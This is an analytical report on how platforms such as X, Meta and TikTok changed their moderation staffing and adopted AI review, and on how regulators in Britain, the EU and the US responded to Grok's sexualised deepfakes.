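Elon Musk cut about half of Twitter's staff a week after buying the company. Yoel Roth, then its head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15%, with front-line moderators affected least. *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023) reported more cuts in January 2023. At least a dozen people lost their jobs in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for Asia-Pacific. Roth's successor, Ella Irwin, said Twitter had removed roles in areas without enough "volume" and had added staff for appeals.

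The most detailed figures are those that X gave Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which published them in January 2024.

| X's staff worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

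Musk's first cuts therefore hit the engineers much harder than the moderators. X reported 2,294 moderators in autumn 2023, 1,849 the following spring and 1,275 in its report for April to September 2024. If these counts cover the same kinds of worker as the Australian ones, X lost 53% of its moderators in two years, and three-quarters of that loss came after May 2023, when few newspapers were still covering the layoffs.

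In May 2024 the European Commission asked X to explain a cut of almost 20% in its moderators and a reduction in the number of EU languages they covered, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*.

The X team that dealt with toxic content and reassured advertisers reportedly shrank from 230 full-time employees to about 20 between October 2022 and September 2023. Latin Times traces the numbers to an *Insider* report of September 2023, in which one unnamed person put the remaining team at around 20 full-time workers. The numbers are sometimes quoted for X's trust and safety staff as a whole, but they can't cover everyone who moderated X, because the company reported more than 2,000 moderators that autumn.

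### What other firms have published

| Firm | Date | Number | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Spring 2024 | About 40,000 | Everyone in safety and security, worldwide |
| Meta | Spring 2024 | About 15,000 | Reviewers worldwide, including contractors |
| YouTube | Autumn 2023 | 16,974 | Moderators, according to an EU official |
| TikTok | January 2024 | About 40,000 | Trust and safety staff worldwide |
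| TikTok | Late 2023 | 6,287 | Moderators for the EU |
| TikTok | First half of 2024 | 6,354 | Moderators for the EU |
| TikTok | December 2024 | 5,807 | Moderators for the EU |
| TikTok | Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | Moderators for the EU |
| TikTok | First half of 2026 | 3,738 | Moderators for the EU |
| Snap | January 2024 | More than 2,000 | Trust and safety staff worldwide |

Meta's totals are too rounded to show much about changes in trust and safety staffing. The company already claimed 40,000 people in this work in 2021, before it announced 21,000 job cuts across the business in late 2022 and early 2023. It told American labour authorities that those cuts included more than 100 positions in trust, integrity and responsibility, but its public total did not change. In May 2026 Meta cut another 8,000 jobs, some of them in its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions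 and platform integrity in South Asia*.

At Google, the known cuts affected small groups of specialists. The *New York Times* reported that layoffs in January 2023 left YouTube with one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse and disinformation, lost about a third of its staff soon afterwards. Neither cut would show up in a count of nearly 17,000 moderators.

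TikTok's EU reports give the clearest record of moderator numbers. The total peaked at 6,354 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*), and *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* (Mobile Marketing Reads) covers the first decline. By the first half of 2026, the total had fallen 41% from its peak, although TikTok had added 64 moderators since the previous report, according to Social Media Today.

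Figures for Microsoft and Amazon are scarcer. In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people to seven, but that team advised the designers of AI products and did not moderate posts. Amazon's streaming service Twitch announced about 400 job cuts the same month and more than 500 in January 2024, but gave no separate number for trust and safety.

Headcounts also don't measure the loss of commitment among the people who stay. Workers told Platformer in 2025 that some colleagues were "quiet quitting" or had taken medical leave for burnout.

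### How many users each moderator serves

In 2024 Social Media Today divided each platform's EU users by the number of moderators listed in its EU report. X had the most users per moderator, and Meta had the fewest. The first row of this table gives those results, and the other rows use different definitions of a user.

| Users per moderator | X | LinkedIn | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first calculated | 60,249 | 41,652 | 22,586 | 17,600 |
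| Without X's logged-out visitors | About 38,000 | 41,652 | 22,586 | 17,600 |
| Also adding Facebook's users to Instagram's | About 38,000 | 41,652 | 22,586 | About 35,000 |

X's user count included people who viewed posts without logging in, which the other platforms' counts apparently did not. In its next report, 63% of X's EU users were logged in. If the share was the same earlier in 2024, X had fewer users per moderator than LinkedIn. Meta's 15,000 reviewers cover both Facebook and Instagram, each with about 260 million EU users, but the original calculation counted only one audience. Adding both doubles Meta's number of users per moderator, putting it above TikTok's, though this counts twice anyone who uses both services.

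A more serious problem is that TikTok reported moderators dedicated to the EU, whereas X and Meta reported their worldwide workforces. Comparing a worldwide workforce with only European users makes a firm look much better staffed than it is. Measured against worldwide users, X has about 297,000 users per moderator and Meta about 200,000. X's ratio is still worse, but it is 1.5 times Meta's instead of 3.4 times, and TikTok looks far better staffed than either.

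TikTok has since lost much of that advantage. In the first half of 2026, it had 189 million EU users and 3,738 moderators, or one moderator per 50,600 users, more than twice the 2024 ratio. X had 1,275 moderators in autumn 2024, or one per 82,600 EU users (52,300 counting only logged-in users). By the original method, TikTok's ratio in 2026 was therefore close to X's in 2024, although X's moderators also covered the rest of the world.

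The ratio of users to moderators can improve without any hiring. Social Media Today reported that X's EU audience fell by about 15% in the second half of 2025 and stayed near that level in 2026. That decline would have lowered X's ratio even if the company had hired no moderators.

According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the largest platforms have had to report in a standard format since February 2026. The template separates a firm's own moderators from external ones and breaks them down by language. This makes comparisons easier, but users per moderator is still a crude measure of workload, because people who mostly watch videos create less work than the same number who post and argue.

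### Languages without moderators

Reviewers can recognise a nude without knowing the language of the post, but they often have to read the caption and replies to judge whether the woman in it consented, or whether a fake news photo is a joke. X's 2024 report lists each moderator's main language and any additional ones, and 1,117 of the 1,275 moderators worked mainly in English.

| Language | X's monthly users in the main EU country | Moderators with it as main language | Moderators with it as additional language |
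|---|---|---|---|
| French | 20.1 million (France) | 67 | 74 |
| German | 17.0 million (Germany) | 69 | 71 |
| Spanish | 16.1 million (Spain) | 15 | 41 |
| Polish | 9.1 million (Poland) | 0 | 1 |
| Dutch | 8.4 million (Netherlands) | 0 | 0 |
| Italian | 8.2 million (Italy) | 1 | 2 |

Many Dutch people post in English, and X could use machine translation for posts in Dutch, but a platform that relies on translation is likely to miss slang and local references, which abusers often use. These moderators also serve the whole world, so the Spanish speakers cover Latin America as well.

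*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six platforms using their EU reports and estimates of how much people post in each language. It finds that the smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic also get far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content. Kroet reports that TikTok covered more languages than X in 2024, lacking dedicated moderators only for languages such as Maltese and Irish. But TikTok had cut its English, French and German moderators while adding people not assigned to any language.

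### The move to AI review

Platforms used software to moderate posts long before 2022. Older systems compared uploads with known abuse material or were trained on thousands of labelled examples of a violation. Newer systems use large language models, which can check a post against a written rule, so a firm can change the rule without first labelling new examples.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy such systems over the next few years to find severe violations, such as scams, more accurately. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it promised to deploy them only once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and to rely less on outside contractors as it did so. Human experts would still make high-risk decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

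*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that AI was handling 50% of Meta's review tasks by June and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The headline overstates the plan, because automating 90% of tasks doesn't necessarily mean replacing 90% of staff. If AI takes the easy cases, the remaining 10% could still require much more than 10% of the original staff hours.

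Meta's figures on the benefits of AI moderation have become less impressive. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer errors, according to a summary on daily.dev. In November the company said that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. The later figures are averages, while AI may be unusually well suited to detecting solicitation.

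*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a much worse account that Meta employees gave *The Guardian*. They said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts they should have left up. Some of the remaining teams had half to two-thirds of their former staff, and users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's average, because a system that does better on millions of English-language scams can do worse on Amharic satire and still do better on average. Meta could settle much of the disagreement by publishing its results by language and type of violation.

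At TikTok the dispute is also about labour rights. In July 2025, moderators in Berlin went on strike over plans to replace them with AI and contractors. The next month, the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, where staff were about to vote on union recognition. Some of those dismissed took legal action, accusing TikTok of union-busting, which it denied. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) quotes Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, as saying that human moderators "protect the public" from what the software misses, including child sexual exploitation and terrorist material.

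TikTok says software made more than 97% of its 188 million video removals in the second quarter of 2026. That percentage doesn't account for posts that people reviewed and left up, or for abusive videos that both software and people missed. The other 3% of removals still comes to more than five million videos. TikTok reported that its automated moderation was 99.1% accurate in late 2024. At that rate, the roughly 98 million uploads it removed automatically in the EU in the first half of 2026 would include nearly 900,000 mistakes.

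### Error rates for software and people

X's report for April to September 2024 separates automated decisions from manual ones, which allows a rare comparison between the two. These are the shares of appeals that succeeded in English-language cases.

| Violation and penalty | Automated decisions overturned | Manual decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct, reach restricted | 56.8% | 45.2% |
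| Violent speech, post removed | 22.6% | 10.0% |
| Child sexual exploitation, account suspended | 0.5% | 3.5% |

X's software did worse on decisions that depended on meaning than on child sexual exploitation, probably because much of the latter work is matching uploads to known images, which takes little judgement. Human moderators presumably handled the less clear-cut cases. Matching can't detect new images, so the 0.5% figure is a poor guide to how well software handles deepfakes.

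The success rate of appeals can't be read as an error rate for all decisions, because users appealed only 3.1% of the automated decisions on hateful conduct and 1.9% of the manual ones, and they probably chose cases they thought they could win. Human moderators also work on the appeals, and may be more willing to overrule software than a colleague. These figures predate the move to large language models.

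Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a more independent check. The centre, certified under EU law, hears disputes about six platforms, including complaints about posts a platform left up that may break its rules. Its cases can expose bad decisions, but they come only from people who know about the centre and choose to complain, so they can't show an overall error rate either.

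Speed is a clearer advantage of automation. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions on eight large platforms in the EU, finds that software made the vast majority of them and that automation was associated with faster decisions. When a fake nude is spreading through a school, removing it an hour sooner may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. In 2020, when the pandemic sent reviewers home, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) drops the demand that it be temporary.

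### Whether headcount predicts safety

To show that more staff make a platform safer, researchers would need a sudden change in staffing while the rules, the software and the news stayed much the same. They would also need an independent measure of how much abuse users saw and how many harmless posts the platform removed, which platforms' EU transparency reports don't supply. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* found that X's report did not meaningfully link the number of hate speech reports it received to the number of posts it removed.

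APC argues that hate and misinformation surged after Musk dismantled much of X's trust and safety operation. It cites a CCDH finding that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common and those for transgender people 62% more common. But APC also blames the return of suspended accounts and the sale of verification badges, and the rise in hate speech that Hickey and colleagues measured began before the purchase. X's answers to the Australian regulator are more direct evidence of the cuts' effects. X said it had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts since the takeover, and 75% slower to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. A smaller staff would be expected to respond more slowly, though reorganisation could also have caused delays.

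The pandemic came closer to a real experiment, because the firms sent reviewers home for reasons unrelated to moderation. YouTube relied more on software in the second quarter of 2020 and removed about 11 million videos, almost twice as many as in the previous quarter. About half of the appeals succeeded, up from about 25%. Facebook acted on about 0.9 million posts about suicide and self-harm, down from 1.7 million, and said that it had fewer reviewers for such material. Losing reviewers therefore seems to have led to more wrongful removals on YouTube and more missed harm on Facebook. However, the pandemic also changed what people posted, and YouTube deliberately accepted more mistakes to remove harmful videos quickly. Software has improved a great deal since then, so losing the same reviewers today could have a smaller effect.

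When a firm closes a moderation centre that handles Dutch, researchers could better test the effect of staffing cuts by comparing abuse in Dutch with abuse in languages whose teams did not change. The same rules and news about the company would affect both. *Language Disparities* provides staffing data for such a study but does not measure harm. *Trading nuance for scale?* covers hundreds of millions of moderation decisions, but the EU database it uses lacks data on language.

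Total headcount would be a poor predictor of how well a platform moderates content, because some jobs affect far more posts than others. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle finds this hard to reconcile with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. The team's job was to prevent major harms from Grok, so its size isn't comparable with the number of moderators at X, which had more than a thousand in late 2024.

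A team that small would have struggled to test an image editor, watch for misuse and build filters at the same time. Its size may help explain why xAI's risk assessment overlooked the possibility of mass abuse. But sexualised pictures from @Grok fell sharply within a week of the first restrictions in January, faster than any firm could recruit and train a large team, so xAI evidently could have restricted the tool earlier with the people it had. A few engineers with the authority to delay the launch could have prevented most of the pictures, which would have helped more than adding a thousand reviewers at X to remove some of them after Grok posted them.

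## Legal duties and what they have changed

A company can reverse its pledges, content rules and staffing decisions whenever it likes, but since 2025, laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union have made some protection against fake nudes compulsory. Some of these duties fall on the person who makes or shares an image, some on the platform that carries it, and some on the provider of the generator.

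### Who has to do what

| Law | Whoever makes or shares the image | The platform | The provider of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Commits a crime by publishing it or threatening to (since May 2025) | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request (since 19 May 2026) | No duty |
| UK Online Safety Act and criminal law | Commits a crime by sharing it, and since 6 February 2026 by creating or requesting it | Must assess the risk, take proportionate steps to keep it from users and remove it swiftly (since March 2025) | Few duties, unless users can share the output or it is pornographic |
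| EU Digital Services Act | No duty; national criminal law applies | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services (since 2023) | No duty, unless the generator is part of such a platform |
| EU AI Act ban | May not use AI to make it, if acting professionally (since 2 December 2026) | No duty | May not offer a system built to make it, or one without adequate safeguards (since 2 December 2026) |

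The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American removal duty, which begins only when someone reports an image. The duty covers deepfakes and copies of the reported image, according to official guidance in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites complaints about platforms that miss the deadline. But a woman who doesn't know that a fake of her exists can't report it, and the Act doesn't require any generator to refuse a request for another fake.

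Platforms in Britain must assess risks before anyone complains. They must also update their risk assessment before significantly changing their service, as Ofcom (2026) noted when it began investigating X. In June 2025 the regulator proposed that platforms compare uploads with known intimate images, much as they already do with child sexual abuse material. This matching would still miss newly made fakes. On 9 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

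The main gap in British law concerns chatbots. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not generally cover pictures that a chatbot makes without searching the internet. It does cover them if users can share them with other users of the chatbot, or if they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. If a man makes a fake nude of his former girlfriend in a private chat, he commits a crime, but the chatbot's provider may have broken only the rule on age checks.

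The risk duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Undressing sites are far smaller. The ten leading ones together drew just over six million visits from the EU in October 2026, according to research cited in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

The EU's new ban, part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers undressing sites. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) describes two ways for a provider to break the ban. The first, which applies to undressing sites, is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The second, which applies to general image generators such as Grok, is to offer a system that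 could foreseeably and reproducibly make such material without reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. A single failure that nobody can repeat might therefore not count as a breach. The regulation's preamble gives refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards.

The ban has gaps too. It protects only identifiable people and, like the AI Act's labelling rules, exempts private use. Enforcement could also be uneven, because by June 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named the authorities that would police the ban. This matters less for Grok, because the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as xAI did. But many undressing sites run on other people's models, so national authorities will have to police those sites.

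### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users from Grok's sexualised images. X replied by the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, taken steps to keep them from users and removed them quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it.

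On 3 February Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over illegal images made with standalone Grok. It was still considering a case about whether xAI kept children away from pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation the same day, and it covered xAI. Two weeks later Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X, in which researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

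Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to concentrate on illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children, without ruling on them, after X fixed a fault that had let some accounts see pornography without proof of age.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. But after nine months, Ofcom had neither cleared X nor formally accused it of a breach. According to its case page, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not yet issued a provisional notice, which X would be able to answer before a final decision.

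### The Commission's case and X's risk reports

The European Commission told X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened an investigation on 26 January. Regulators also began looking at X under EU data protection law, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The Commission's case was still unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a critical test of the Digital Services Act.

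The law requires X to identify, analyse and reduce the risks that its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread on the platform as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. X could argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle's argument is most convincing for the @Grok account, which published its pictures directly on X. The omission is most serious in the latest report, since xAI launched Grok only in November 2023 and the @Grok account could not create pictures until March 2025.

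An assessment would not necessarily have prevented the abuse, since xAI did assess the risk of sexualised deepfakes and rated it low. But if X's reports had covered Grok, the Commission and outside researchers would have had an assessment to challenge before the edit button appeared.

Ofcom also has doubts about Meta's risk assessments. On 6 October it opened its *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), which covers Meta's duty to assess risks to children as well.

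### Lawsuits, American states and foreign blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised stronger safeguards. A block works much faster than an investigation, but it cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot harmlessly.

No federal law in the United States requires generators to refuse sexual deepfakes, so states have tried to make up for the lack of one. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January and sent it a cease-and-desist letter two days later. The two attorneys general who sued Musk's companies in November went further and asked courts to hold the companies responsible for how they designed Grok.

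Minnesota passed a law against undressing technology itself, and in July xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for undressing apps or for Musk, but he thinks xAI has a good case because the law is badly drafted and far too broad.

Victims have also sued. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January over pictures that Grok had made of her. Vergnolle mentions accusations in other cases that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". One issue for the courts is whether Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also covers pictures that a company's own model produces at a user's request.

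xAI has also put the blame on users. In July it sued one over child sexual abuse material made with Grok, while other people were suing xAI over the same kind of material, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount on Techdirt. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make such images, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. Users who make such pictures deserve punishment, but prosecuting them one at a time can't replace a filter that refuses the request.

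### Changes that followed legal pressure

| Legal pressure | What X or xAI did next | Evidence that the pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026: Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January | 8 January: limits image generation through @Grok to paying users | Timing |
| 10–12 January: two countries block Grok and Ofcom opens its case | 14 January: announces a block on sexualised edits of real people | Timing, and a further block that depends on local law |
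| Ofcom finds a fault in X's age checks | By 14 October: X fixes it | X acted after Ofcom raised the fault |
| December 2025: Ofcom starts checking how platforms handle reported hate and terror posts | 15 May: X promises faster review, and later meets its targets | X made the promises to Ofcom |
| December 2025: the Commission fines X €120 million | July 2026: X offers changes that the Commission accepts | The changes address the breaches behind the fine |

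The cause of the January restrictions is the hardest to establish. X and xAI said they had started their own inquiry on 28 December, a week before Ofcom wrote to them. Newspapers were covering the abuse every day, and advertisers and app stores could also have pressured the companies.

The wording of X's announcement on 14 January is better evidence than its timing that the company was responding to the law. Part of the new block applied only where pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear were illegal. The restrictions also began with the public account on X, which Ofcom could investigate, while Grok's private chatbot kept producing sexualised images of reporters for at least two more weeks. A company responding to the law would be expected to start with the public account, but so would one worried only about its reputation, because the embarrassing pictures came from that account.

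The link is clearest for the age checks. Ofcom found a specific fault, told X about it and reported that X made immediate changes. But the fault occurred only under particular conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation.

A change to standalone Grok may matter more for deepfakes. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports that Musk's company blocked people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content in the Grok app. Ofcom could not pursue xAI for making illegal fake nudes there, but it could ask about age checks on pornography. A rule meant to keep children from seeing pornography may thus have given some protection to adults whose photos others wanted to sexualise. The block would not stop swimwear images that fall short of pornography.

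### Faster review of hate and terror posts

X's commitments on hate and terror posts are the easiest to measure. Ofcom (2026) announced that X had promised to review British users' reports of suspected illegal posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X also agreed to provide figures every quarter for a year. In October, X's first set of figures showed that it had met both targets. Ofcom plans to check X's figures with its own tests.

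Even if the figures are accurate, the targets allow long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in ten hours each, the other 15% could take an average of more than four days and X would still meet both targets. The targets also cover only the review of posts, not their removal, so X could review every report within an hour, wrongly leave every post up and still meet both.

Ofcom remained concerned about what happened after the review. It doubted how well X's tools removed illegal posts, and the same material appeared to keep returning, according to Punto Informatico. Organisations that X had promised to consult differed on whether it had kept in touch. Iman Atta, who runs Tell MAMA, a group that records anti-Muslim abuse, had warned in May that the test would be whether the promises were delivered.

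Legal pressure therefore seems to have made X faster at a task Ofcom could measure. It isn't yet clear that British users see less illegal hate. A target based on how often illegal posts reappear would measure that more closely.

### Early evidence from the other laws

The FTC began its work on the Take It Down Act with warning letters, which it had sent to a dozen websites by 20 May, the day after the removal duty began, according to Newsroom America. To judge whether the duty works, outsiders would need to know what share of valid requests platforms met within 48 hours and how many removals were mistaken. The official guidance republished in September explains what victims are entitled to but gives neither figure.

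Ofcom has achieved more through enforcement against smaller sites. By January 2026 it had issued six fines, including one against an AI undressing site for weak age checks, not for undressing people without their consent. It also reported that pornography providers had added age checks, that services where child sexual abuse material was distributed had begun matching uploads against known images, and that some high-risk sites had become unavailable in Britain. Another pornography provider introduced age checks in September, when Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000, including £30,000 for not answering a request for information.

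These cases show that companies did what the law required, but not that users are safer. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports that the share of British children who came across harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months of the child-safety duties. That share could stay the same even if children saw such content less often, and nine months is a short time. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat a new age check as proof of less harm.

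The EU ban had little visible effect on its first day. Researchers working for the Green group in the European Parliament found nine of the ten leading undressing sites still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Together the ten sites had about 38 million visits worldwide in October. The check was too early to show whether the ban will work, but the operators had known the date since July, and most of them evidently saw no need to close before it.

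The Commission has sent formal requests to Apple, Google and Meta, whose services help people find the sites, asking how they prevent undressing tools from spreading. These companies have far more to lose than an anonymous site operator. Firms still lack final guidance on what the ban requires. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

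### Wrongful removals and free speech

Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the Take It Down Act's removal duty before it became law. A platform has 48 hours to decide whether an image is intimate, whether it shows the person complaining and whether that person consented. The platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves the image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so the safest course is to remove almost every reported image. The Act doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted an image appeal.

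Supporters can reply that the law covers only intimate images, and that wrongly removing a lawful picture is less serious than leaving up a fake nude. A platform can restore the lawful picture a week later, but it can't recall copies of a fake nude that have gone round a school. This justifies a short deadline for removal but not the lack of an appeal, because an appeal wouldn't harm victims if the image stayed down while the platform considered it.

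British law puts less pressure on platforms over individual moderation decisions. Ofcom judges whether a platform has suitable systems and does not tell it which posts to take down. The Online Safety Act also does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

Banning an AI generator can also block its lawful uses. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group that studies automated decisions, warned in April that the EU ban could go too far, particularly for open-source AI. It wanted the law to exempt providers that had adequate safeguards or corrected misuse, and generally to allow pictures of people who don't exist. The final text met part of this request, as providers of general image tools violate the ban only if their safeguards are inadequate. Developers of open models still face a difficulty because other people can remove their safeguards.

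### American pressure and slow cases

European regulators also face opposition from Washington. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have the Commission's €120 million fine annulled. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that this was the department's second intervention in three months on behalf of a Musk company. The Commission replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens, and said it was ready to defend the fine in court.

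The pressure has not entirely stopped enforcement. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted changes X had already proposed in July to address the breaches. X is making these changes while contesting the fine. The fine concerned matters such as misleading verification badges, so it doesn't show that the Commission would be equally firm about Grok. Vergnolle fears that if regulators can't act when children are the victims, they will do no better with disinformation, which is far less clearly illegal.

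Slow enforcement may be the more serious weakness. The Commission took two years to fine X. If the Grok case takes as long, a decision will come in early 2028, two years after the abuse. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, made a similar complaint about the undressing ban: "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras."

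Ofcom says it must give companies a full chance to respond, so that its decisions "are robust, effective, and that they stick". X's court challenge shows that this concern is real. Companies can also change their conduct while a case is open, as X did with its age checks.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner moved faster, publishing findings against X and xAI within six months of the scandal, but can't impose fines.
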